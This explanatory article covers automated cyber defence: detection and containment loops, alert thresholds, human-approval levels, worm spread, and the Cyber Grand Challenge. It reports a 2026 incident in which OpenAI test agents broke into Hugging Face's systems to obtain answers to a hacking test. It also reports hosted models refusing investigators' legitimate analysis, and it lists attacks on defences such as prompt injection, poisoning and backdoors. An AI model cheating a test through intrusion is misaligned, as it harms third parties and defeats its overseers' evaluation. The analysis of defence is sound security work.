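# Fully automated cyber defence and how attackers can manipulate its learned components

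## What an automated cyber defence consists of

An automated cyber defence detects attacks on a computer network, chooses a response and carries it out without a person approving each action. The response is usually containment, which limits what an intruder can do, for example by cutting a machine off from the network, disabling a user account or blocking an internet address. These systems increasingly rely on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers.

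The term covers products that differ widely in how much they do. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute, reserved it for systems that work out their own courses of action across a whole network, from hardening to recovery, without direct human tasking. The study found no such system in operational use, though narrower systems that detect and contain attacks were already in use. Microsoft reports that in one 2023 case, attackers tried to encrypt a company's machines over the network about half an hour after they became active. Microsoft's software had already contained the user account they were using, so the encryption failed on the machines it protected.

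### One intrusion through the loop

For example, an attacker might steal an accounts clerk's password with a fake log-in page and use it to enter the company's virtual private network (VPN, the gateway for staff working remotely). The attacker could then get onto the clerk's workstation, copy more passwords from its memory and use one to log in to a file server. The workstation is the foothold, and security staff call the step from there to the server lateral movement.

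The defence works as a loop. The system first reads telemetry, which consists of logs, network records and process events (records of which program started which). Here the telemetry would show a log-in from an unfamiliar address, a tool reading password memory, and a workstation connecting to a server it had never contacted before. A detector turns some of these records into alerts. The system joins the alerts into one incident, works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and picks a response. It then acts, for example by disabling the clerk's account and isolating the workstation. Afterwards an analyst confirms or overturns the verdict, and engineers use the analyst's decision to train the next version of the detector.

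Microsoft describes the middle of this loop in much the same way for automatic attack disruption, a function of its Defender security suite. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes a real intrusion similar to the example. The attackers entered a manufacturer's network, presumably through its VPN, and began extracting stored credentials from many machines at once. Defender detected this and contained the account they were using. They still obtained an administrator's credentials, possibly through machines that had no Defender sensor, and a loop can respond only to activity that its telemetry covers.

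Microsoft has also published timings for an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, where a malicious file used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Two detectors fired at 09:23:20. The system correlated the alerts and selected a response, isolating the machine, at 09:25:02, 102 seconds later. It started the isolation at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28, so the full response took 128 seconds, without any action by an analyst. These times are measured from the first alert, but Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file earlier, between 08:30 and 09:22. Microsoft also chose this successful case to illustrate a new feature, so it doesn't establish how often the system responds this well.

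### Keeping intruders out

The detection and response described so far happen after an attacker has got in. *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021) separates them from prevention, which leaves an intruder fewer ways in through secure configuration, tight control over user privileges, and finding and patching software flaws. Programs can do some of this too. A cyber reasoning system finds, proves and patches software flaws without human help.

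Patching and containment cannot replace each other. No software patch would have stopped the intruder in the accounts department, who used a valid password on a working gateway. The two methods also carry different risks. A bad patch can break a program, but engineers can usually test it before release. A mistaken containment action disrupts a user's work immediately, and the attacker may have helped produce the evidence for it.

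### Rules, scores and thresholds

The oldest detectors are rules. An antivirus signature is a sequence of bytes taken from a known malicious file. A network rule might raise an alert whenever a machine contacts a website that known malware uses. These rules run fast and raise few false alarms, but they miss almost anything new. Malware authors exploit this by writing code that changes its form every time it spreads. Musser and Garriott cite an estimate that up to 94 percent of malicious programs had such traits in 2018.

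A learned detector replaces the list with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes after training on examples that people have labelled. The spam filters of the early 2000s are a simple example. Their designers calculated, for each word, the probability that an email containing it was spam. The filter combined the probabilities of the words in a new email into a single score and blocked the email if the score exceeded a preset threshold.

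One common way to combine two words, if spam and legitimate mail are equally frequent and the words occur independently, is

score = *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)).

Two words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of 0.97. With the threshold at 0.95, the filter blocks the email. If the sender adds one innocent word with a probability of 0.1, the score falls to 0.80 and the email goes through. Modern classifiers weigh far more than words, but they still turn an input into a score, and whoever writes the input has some control over the score.

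The threshold sets the balance between two errors. A false positive is an alarm about something harmless, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector wrongly flags only a small share of harmless events. Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which 100 belong to attacks, and its detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the harmless events. The detector then produces 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. That rate is roughly tolerable when an analyst reviews the alarms, but not when a system disables an account at every alarm.

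This is why vendors hold automatic containment to a stricter standard than alerting. Microsoft reports that its containment actions have a precision of 99 percent or higher. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, so if the figure holds, at most one containment in a hundred hits something harmless. Microsoft measured this itself, on the attacks that happened to occur. Precision also excludes false negatives, so a detector that fired only once a year would score 100 percent if that one verdict was correct.

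Anomaly detection builds a baseline of normal behaviour for a user, a machine or a network and flags departures from it, such as a clerk's workstation suddenly connecting to a file server. In principle this catches attacks nobody has seen before, but normal behaviour varies a great deal, and Musser and Garriott describe false positives as a long-standing complaint. When millions of employees began working from home in 2020, many companies' baselines stopped being useful until the systems had learned new ones. Many organisations therefore use anomaly detection only to complement detectors that look for known kinds of attack.

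Commercial products now combine all of this. According to Prinos and Brush (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, the leading products for protecting individual machines used to rely on rules that the customer configures, but now also use autonomous AI components, which are increasingly replacing those rules. Customers cannot see inside these components. Microsoft lists graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models among the components of its attack disruption feature.

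Two newer kinds of learned component decide how to respond to attacks as well as detecting them. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act repeatedly in an environment, usually a simulated network, and giving it a numerical reward or penalty after each step. Training continues until the agent has a policy for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent loses 2 points when an attacker compromises a machine, loses 1 for restoring a machine and gains 0.1 for taking no action.

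A language-model agent is built around a large language model, which can process alerts and logs as text, select what to look up next and operate other software. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (*The Cyber Defense Review*, 2026) use the term for systems of this kind that can act at least partly without direct human oversight.

### How much the machine may do alone

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper that reports no experiments of its own, distinguishes three levels of human involvement. A person in the loop approves each action before the machine executes it. A person on the loop watches the machine act by itself within preset limits and can veto or halt it. A person out of the loop learns about the action afterwards or not at all.

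The term "human-in-the-loop" has no settled meaning. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses it for a level at which software carries out defined tasks by itself and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. A system described as having a human in the loop therefore does not necessarily need an analyst's approval for each action.

According to the CSET study, an agent that waits for a person at every step loses its main advantage, speed. But some steps, such as stopping a service or wiping a user's computer, can do real damage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes setting the level of human approval for each action based on how bad a mistake would be, how easily someone can undo it (which gets the most weight), how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can shape the inputs. An agent may rank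 alerts without human involvement. It may block an address subject to a human veto if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a production machine, one that the business runs on, subject to a veto only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it; otherwise a person has to approve. Retraining a detector on newly collected data always needs sign-off from a named owner, because an attacker may have supplied some of the data.

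Mail filtering has been automatic for decades, and wrongly moving a message to the spam folder does little harm. Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge* also removes malicious messages from mailboxes up to 48 hours after delivery, without notifying the user. Quarantining malware is also routine. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists full automation as the default for most customers who joined since August 2020. At this level, the software deals with malicious files by itself, and staff can reverse the action. Customers can instead choose "semi" automation, which in one variant requires approval for files in operating-system folders. If nobody responds to an approval request within seven days, it lapses.

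Shutting down a production server also cuts off everyone who depends on it. Microsoft's automatic isolation covers only workstations, lasts for a limited time, and ends early if staff release the machine. For critical machines, the company describes narrower blocking meant to stop an attack from spreading while the machine keeps running.

Even at the "semi" setting, attack disruption carries out containment without manual approval, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. To exempt a group of machines, an administrator has to switch off automated response for that group entirely, which Microsoft advises against for all but a few devices.

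Surveys suggest that most security teams still see themselves as approving what their AI does. In one by Darktrace, which sells AI-based security products, 14 percent of security professionals said that AI in their operations centre could take some remediation actions alone, 70 percent said it could act with human approval, and 13 percent said it only made recommendations. These answers seem inconsistent with Microsoft's defaults, perhaps because respondents do not count mail filtering and file quarantine as AI acting alone, or do not know what their products are set to do. A survey by SANS, a security training organisation, asked about automation of any kind. Phishing response was the most common use at 52 percent, ahead of vulnerability management at 43 percent.

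### Where an attacker can reach in

An intruder on the network produces part of the telemetry, and so has some influence over every later stage. The intruder can use this influence to hide an attack or to turn the defence against its owner. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an attacker who sets off high-confidence detections so that automatic containment disables legitimate access. The table follows the loop through the example of the stolen password.

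| Stage | In the example | What an attacker can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Collect telemetry | Sensors record the log-in, the password tool and the connection to the server | The input: the attacker's own actions, and any text they leave in file names, log entries or emails |
| Detect | A classifier scores the events, and those above the threshold become alerts | The input again, altered so that the score stays below the threshold (evasion) |
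| Decide | A trained policy or a language model picks a response | The observations the policy acts on, and the text the language model reads, which can contain instructions (prompt injection) |
| Act | The system disables the account and isolates the workstation | The action triggered: a staged false alarm can direct it at a legitimate user or machine (induced false positive) |
| Learn from the result | Engineers retrain the detector on the new telemetry and the analysts' verdicts | The training data and feedback (poisoning), including hidden patterns that later produce an answer of the attacker's choosing (a backdoor) |

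## The argument that people are too slow

The case for letting software respond without approval rests mostly on time. A response helps only if it takes effect before the attack has done its damage. As an inequality:

*T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(act) < *T*(damage)

Detection time runs from the start of the attack to the first alert, decision time from the alert to the choice of a response, and action time from that choice until the response takes effect. Damage time runs from the start of the attack to the harm the defender wants to prevent, such as the encryption of a file server.

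Requiring human approval mainly adds to the time it takes to decide on a response. An analyst may need several minutes to read an alert and check the logs, or hours if the alert arrives at night when nobody is on duty. Software can decide in seconds. Supporters of full automation argue that attacks now cause damage so quickly that a defence that waits for a person will respond too late.

In the QNET incident, Microsoft's software took 128 seconds to decide and act, but someone had opened the malicious file between 1 and 53 minutes before the first alert. Detection, decision and action therefore took about 3 to 55 minutes in total, and detection may have taken up nearly all of that time, even though no person was involved.

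How quickly a defender must respond depends on what the defender counts as damage. An attacker who logs in as an accounts clerk can read the clerk's files at once, but needs longer to reach the file server and encrypt it. A response after ten minutes may be too late to protect the clerk's files but early enough to save the server.

### Computer worms

The argument grew out of research on worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) predicted worms much faster than any seen before. They estimated that such a worm could arguably take over 10 million machines. They called for a counterpart to the US Centers for Disease Control to deal with worms and viruses, rather than relying on software alone.

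A simple worm picks internet addresses at random and tries to infect whatever it finds there. At first almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, so the number of infected machines doubles at a steady rate. Later, more and more attempts hit machines that already carry the worm. If *a* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, then

d*a*/d*t* = *K* *a* (1 − *a*),

where *K* is the number of new machines that one infected machine infects per second at the start. *K* equals ln 2 divided by the initial doubling time.

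The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, provided a test of the prediction in January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its initial doubling time as 8.5 seconds. At that rate, if nothing slowed it, the worm would spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 16.2 doublings, or 2.3 minutes. The equation includes a slowdown as uninfected machines run out, so it predicts that half of the 75,000 machines are infected after 2.3 minutes and 90 percent after about 2.7.

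With this kind of growth, a short delay lets a worm infect many more machines. According to the same equation, a defence that stopped the worm everywhere after one minute would have limited it to about 130 machines, compared with about 14,000 after two minutes.

The real worm started at the predicted pace and then fell behind it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, reports that the simple model fitted about the first 40 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the worm reached its full rate of more than 55 million probes per second across the internet after about three minutes. By then its copies were competing for bandwidth, and growth slowed. It still infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

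These measurements have gaps. The best data came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that recorded every packet sent to it. The recording failed for a while about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak. The worm's author also made mistakes in its random-number generator, so some copies never probed the addresses the researchers monitored. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treated that as a lower bound. They could not tell exactly when most of those machines were infected.

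Slammer spread quickly because it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. The Code Red worm of 2001 had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, and its numbers doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, it would take about 11 hours to spread from one machine to the 359,000 it infected, which leaves people time to respond.

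Within an hour, administrators at many sites had begun blocking the type of traffic that the Slammer worm used. This freed up bandwidth, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. They concluded that defences against worms had to detect and respond automatically.

But speed alone isn't enough. *Internet Quarantine*, another 2003 paper by Moore and three co-authors, models worm containment with three variables: how soon the defence reacts, what it blocks, and how much of the internet uses it. If a fast filter protects only a few networks, the worm can still spread through the rest.

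Automatic responses can also be too slow if a worm spreads fast enough. Granneman, in *The math behind Flash Worms*, quotes a 2004 paper by Staniford, Moore, Paxson and Weaver on worms that carry a list of vulnerable machines and so don't have to search for targets. The four had earlier estimated that such a worm could infect a million machines in under 30 seconds. In the 2004 simulation, it reached 95 percent of them in 510 milliseconds. A defence that has to gather evidence from several places before it acts could hardly finish in that time, so almost all of the protection against such a worm would have to be in place beforehand.

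### How fast attackers are now

Most intrusions are slower than worms. The attacker breaks into one machine, looks around, and moves on to others. The security industry usually measures this speed by breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the first move onto another machine. CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting and stopping intrusions, put the average for 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds.

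CrowdStrike calculates these figures from its own observations of intrusions by criminal groups. The average excludes intruders who never reach a second machine, because they have no breakout time. The company also gains when customers conclude that they need faster protection. The figures may still be accurate, but the intrusions behind them are not a random sample of attacks.

An analyst who opens an alert after five minutes and decides within another ten would beat the average breakout time of 29 minutes, provided that the alert came early. But the average doesn't show how many intruders moved in under 15 minutes. Nobody could approve a response within the minimum of 27 seconds, and Microsoft's software at QNET would have missed that deadline too. Reaching a second machine is usually only a step towards the intruder's goal, though, so a response after the breakout may still prevent the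 damage.

Another measure is time to exploit, the time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. Software makers normally release a patch when they announce a flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.

In November 2026 Google reported that an attacker had automated this whole process. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026), Google's researchers found a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Software on it, which Google calls exploit_agent, used several language models to compare popular website programs before and after security fixes. It then wrote an attack for the flaw it found and launched it against sites still running the old version, without waiting for approval. The server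 also held data stolen from victims. Google's researchers said it was the first time they had seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in through them with no person involved.

Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) describes an August 2026 attack on PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Two flaws together could let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Within four days of the flaws' disclosure, attackers had apparently used language models to write and test an exploit and select targets, and had attacked on a large scale.

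Both findings are individual cases, and neither gives a rate. Mynavi News also reports that Google acknowledged that many exploits written by language models do not work, and that agents can generate so much traffic that they are easier to detect than a conventional attacker. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) is a short notice announcing the report, and it is less cautious. It states that defending at human speed against machine-speed threats isn't feasible, and then advertises Google's own AI defence product.

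AI also cannot explain all of the speed in the earlier figures. Hindustan Times points out that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches in its annual M-Trends report in March 2026. CrowdStrike's 27-second case dates from 2025. By September 2026 Google's assessment had changed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI was measurably changing the pace of both.

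Time to exploit and breakout time call for different kinds of automation. Four days is plenty of time for a person to approve a patch. The delay comes from testing the patch and installing it on every machine, so automated patching could help even if a person approves each change. A 29-minute breakout leaves far less time for approval, and the intruder is already inside when those 29 minutes start.

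### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off, and no person directed the individual steps. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

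Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, some of which took place outside Hugging Face. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to Saturday 11 July. Most of the times below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT services firm noze.

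| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action, outside Hugging Face |
| Saturday 11 July | The agents enter production systems and take 7,677 actions in one day |
| 11 July, 19:53 | They gain full control of a server |
| 11 July, 21:23 | They connect a compromised server to the company's private network |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator rights over several groups of servers |
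| Sunday 12 July | They use stolen credentials to reach internal systems and source code |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after the security team cut network access |

According to the timeline, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, so the company did not detect the attack instantly. Its early statements could give the impression that it caught the attack almost at once. Fortune (2026) quoted its chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the company believed it had caught the attack before the humans behind it became involved, and that this had made the attack easier to beat. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection and response to "earlier this week", which points to the Monday. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* mistakenly gives 16 July,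 the date of the public announcement, as the date of containment.

Hugging Face already had a language model in its detection system to triage alerts, separating the important ones from the routine ones, and the company says that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. But the warning did not reach a person in time. Tech Trenches reports that the system connected the signals and then failed to alert the team on call. According to noze, several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but the system never raised the alert to the right level of urgency, and nobody put the signals together.

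These accounts differ on how far the correlation got during the attack, but in all of them the alert never became urgent enough. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which fits that diagnosis.

Part of the difficulty was that no single event looked very serious. SANS notes that each of the agents' early probes stayed below the level at which an alert is escalated. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, which hid the few that succeeded. The agents also did not need to be especially quick at any one step. On their busiest day, they averaged one action every 11 seconds. They kept going, and when Hugging Face blocked one channel, they switched to another.

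The detection time in the inequality was more than two days. An analyst who took ten minutes to decide what to do would have added less than half a percent. On the Saturday evening, almost three hours passed between the agents taking over a server and gaining administrator rights over several groups of servers. A responder paged at the start of that period might have had time to stop them, though it is hard to know whether anyone could have made sense of the scattered evidence that quickly.

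The agents reached what they were looking for, five datasets with solutions to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models, datasets or software it publishes. This may owe more to the attacker's aims than to the defence. Fortune (2026) later quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agents ran every destructive command to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would have had administrator rights for about a day and a half.

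### When the hosted models refused

After cutting off the agents, Hugging Face still had to find out which systems they had entered and which credentials they had stolen, because an intruder with a valid credential can come back. During its response, the company had recovered logs of the agents' activity from an outside server they had used as a base. The agents had encrypted much of their traffic, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. To recover the rest, investigators had to reproduce the agents' encryption key.

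Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models that run on their providers' servers. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the timeline names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The switch also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

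The refusals delayed the investigation, but they do not explain why the agents went unnoticed over the weekend, because Hugging Face recovered the logs only after it had begun acting against the intrusion. Despite the delay, the investigation had made useful progress by 20 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day to help revoke the stolen credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

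Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. His company's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in that view. In its written disclosure, Hugging Face recommends more narrowly that defenders choose and test a model before an incident, and that the model run on their own hardware. The company adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. SANS also advises having a tested replacement model, because requesting an exception from the provider may take too long in an emergency.

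### How much depends on speed

Both Slammer and the agents at Hugging Face got in through weaknesses that the victims could have removed beforehand. Slammer exploited a flaw that a researcher had found in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. A patched server had no damage time, because the worm could not infect it.

Hugging Face describes the weaknesses in its systems as familiar and says a capable human attacker could also have found them. They included credentials that stayed valid for too long and accounts with more access than they needed. The stolen credential that gave access to several groups of servers had administrator rights only because of a configuration error. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) recommends the standard remedies of minimal access rights, short-lived credentials and monitoring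 of the accounts that programs use. It describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

That is a good reason to fix ordinary weaknesses first, since having fewer of them lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, but speed still matters because a faster response leaves the attacker fewer attempts. Suppose each attempt has one chance in a thousand of finding a usable weakness, independently of the others. At the agents' busiest pace, a defence that stops them after ten minutes allows about 50 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 percent. After 5,000 attempts, or roughly 16 hours, the chance is over 99 percent. The numbers are invented, but the effect they illustrate is consistent with Hugging Face's own conclusion that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more damaging.

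Defenders can also respond faster without making decisions faster. At Hugging Face, almost all of the delay came before anyone had a decision to make, so better paging would have saved far more time than removing human approval. To speed up detection, SANS also recommends planting fake credentials and fake servers. Because no legitimate user has any reason to touch them, even one use of a fake credential is strong evidence of an intruder, unlike a single failed log-in. SANS argues that AI agents cannot easily distinguish these fakes from real credentials and servers.

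When people would take too long to decide during an attack, they can decide in advance. An administrator can approve a rule that isolates a workstation for an hour whenever someone uses a fake credential on it. The software then acts within seconds, but it can only apply the rule. Moore and colleagues' conclusion that worm defences must be automatic is compatible with this. Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and went to a port (a numbered channel for one type of traffic) that few important services used. A filter approved beforehand could have blocked them with little risk.

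Rules of this kind work best when the sign of an attack is clear and the response does little harm. Moore and colleagues warn that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. The agents at Hugging Face changed channels whenever the defence blocked one. An administrator can approve the first block in advance, but would have trouble listing every response that might be needed after it.

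The case for a system that works out its own responses is therefore strongest when the attacker adapts within minutes and no responder is available. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) predicts that future AI systems will carry out entire attacks at machine speed, which would also give people less chance to de-escalate a conflict. It also warns that defenders still face persistent problems in making AI systems reliable. The time inequality doesn't account for reliability, because it only gives the deadline for a response. A system that isolates the wrong server within two seconds would meet that deadline but make the situation worse.

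## The Cyber Grand Challenge: machines that defended themselves without people

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016 to find out whether machines could defend software without human help. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the agency wanted systems that could reason about flaws, write patches and deploy them on a network in real time. The contest therefore tested patching rather than containment, and the organisers deducted points for patches that broke a program or slowed it down.

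The format was capture the flag, a game in which each team defends its own copies of a set of programs and attacks other teams' copies. Davidson's *A League of Extraordinary Machines* reports 104 teams at the start, 28 in the qualifier and seven in the final. In the qualifier on 3 June 2015, each system had 24 hours to analyse 131 previously unseen programs. The final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, had 96 rounds and lasted a little more than nine hours, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

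Each finalist had built a cyber reasoning system and could not touch it during the game. In every round, a system could submit patched versions of its own programs, proofs of vulnerability against its rivals' versions, and filter rules for its network traffic. A central referee ran all of these and measured the results.

### From a crash to a patch

The machines received the programs as binaries, the machine code that a processor executes, without the source code. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how the team's system, Mechanical Phish, handled them. The search for flaws began with fuzzing, which means repeatedly running a program on altered inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer recorded which jumps between blocks of code each input caused. It prioritised inputs that caused a new jump and altered them further, so the search gradually reached more of the program.

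Fuzzing has trouble with exact checks. Suppose a program runs its flawed code only if the first four bytes of the input equal a password, and compares all four at once. Trying all 256⁴ combinations, or about 4.3 billion, at 1,000 runs per second would take almost 50 days.

Symbolic execution gets past such a check easily. It runs the program with unknowns in place of the input and records the condition they must satisfy at each branch. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then calculates an input that makes the program follow a chosen path. In the example, the solver would work out the password from the comparison. But the number of paths can double at every branch, so thirty branches in a row can allow more than a billion paths.

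Mechanical Phish combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. It symbolically executed only the inputs that the fuzzer had marked as interesting, looked for branches the fuzzer had never taken, and calculated inputs that would take them. The fuzzer then continued from those inputs. Mayhem, the eventual winner, worked similarly. Brumley (2018), whose company built Mayhem, reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing found 67 percent of the bugs Mayhem found and symbolic execution 33 percent, but that the fuzzer often found a bug only after symbolic execution had reached the right part of the program.

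A crash alone earned no points in the final. The machine had to turn it into a proof of vulnerability. One common way to do this starts with a buffer overflow. A program might reserve 64 bytes of memory for a name but copy in however many bytes arrive. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which may include the return address, where the processor continues when the current function ends. If it does, whoever writes the input can choose what the processor runs next.

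The referee accepted two kinds of proof. The first was a crash that left values agreed with the referee beforehand in two of the processor's registers (its small internal stores). One of these had to be the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The attacker had to control at least 20 bits of each register, and a random crash would match 40 bits only about once in a trillion times. The second was a leak of four consecutive bytes from a secret page of memory.

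To build a controlled crash, Mechanical Phish changed a crashing input one byte at a time to see which bytes ended up in which register. A slower component used symbolic execution for programs that transformed the bytes in complicated ways. The system found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. Part of the shortfall came from a stray check in its code that made it skip every challenge made up of several programs.

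The next step was to rewrite the binary. Mechanical Phish relied on general hardening, which it could apply without knowing where the flaw was. For example, its patched programs scrambled each return address with a random number before storing it and unscrambled it before use. An overflow could still overwrite the address, but the unscrambling would make the attacker's value useless. Mayhem also applied general hardening, and when it found a specific bug, it added safety checks there. It generated tests from the original program and replayed them on the patched version to check whether the patch had broken or slowed the program.

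Finally, the machine had to decide whether to deploy the patch. Brumley explains that if a patch added 5 percent overhead, Mayhem might hold it back unless someone seemed to be attacking the program.

Little of this appears to have been learned from training data. The *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers Mayhem and Mechanical Phish under symbolic execution and fuzzing, and neither Brumley nor Team Shellphish mentions a trained model. Engineers wrote the rules and often picked the numbers in them by hand. For instance, Mechanical Phish did not protect a function's return address if more than five other functions called it, because the team assumed that such widely used code was unlikely to contain bugs.

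### The value of a patch

In each round of the final, the referee scored every program separately:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability, scored from 0 to 1, measured how much of the program still worked after patching and how much extra time and memory the patched program needed. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy during that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rewarded attacks and was 1 + *n*/6, where *n* is how many of the six rivals' copies the machine exploited.

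| Situation in one round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect patch, and exploits that work on all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Perfect patch, no exploits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| No patch, and no rival exploits the program | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| No patch, and a rival exploits the program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Patch that stops every exploit but halves availability, no exploits | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
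| Round in which a new patch goes in | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

So a machine with a perfect defence scored the maximum of 400 only if it also attacked successfully. A patch that stopped every exploit but halved availability was worth no more than leaving the program open to attack. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who designed the scoring, chose the zero in the last row to reproduce the cost of downtime and discourage constant patching (*House Rules*, 2018).

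These rules allow a simple calculation of when to patch in advance. Suppose the patch is perfect and the machine has no exploit of its own for that program. Patching costs it 200 points once, and it gains 100 points in each later round in which a rival would have exploited the original. If *p* is the probability that a rival develops a working exploit, and *k* is the number of rounds in which that exploit would succeed, patching pays on average when

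100*pk* > 200, or *pk* > 2.

Team Shellphish expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of the programs. At that rate, patching is worthwhile if an exploit would otherwise work for at least three rounds, and the team's system, Mechanical Phish, patched nearly everything. Price and colleagues count successful exploits against only 20 of the 82 challenge sets (each one program or a few working together), or 24 percent. At that rate, patching is worthwhile only if an exploit would otherwise work for at least nine rounds. The rules guaranteed only ten rounds for each challenge set, and a patch could take effect in the third round at the earliest.

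### A system tuned to the wrong measurements

Availability multiplies the rest of the score, so a machine that does poorly on it can lose most of its points even if its other parts work well. This happened to the security company Trail of Bits in the qualifier, which used the same three factors with slightly different rules. The company's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that its system found flaws in 65 of the 131 programs, the second-highest number, and rewrote 94. It finished ninth, and only the top seven advanced.

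The programs that Trail of Bits patched ran too slowly. DARPA had kept the official measuring tools secret so that nobody could tailor patches to them, so Trail of Bits built its own. Using these, its engineers found that the patched programs used little extra processor time but too much memory, so they reduced memory use at the expense of processor time.

| Median overhead | Processor time | Memory |
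|---|---|---|
| Worst patching method, by the team's own measurements | 33% | 69% |
| Official measurement in the qualifier | 76% | 28% |

By its own measurements, Trail of Bits' system scored 106, which would have placed it second, but its official score was 21.36. The system produced all its patches by the same method, so the same error affected program after program. Trail of Bits could have caught the error at either of two rehearsals with the official tools, but its patching wasn't fully working until after the second. The rules barred anyone from stepping in during the qualifier.

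Mechanical Phish had a milder version of this problem in the final. Earlier tests had suggested that fewer than 2 percent of its patches would break a program or slow it down too much, so Team Shellphish chose not to test patches thoroughly during the game. The machine then had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches (22 percent), ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow.

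### Machines that did worse than nothing

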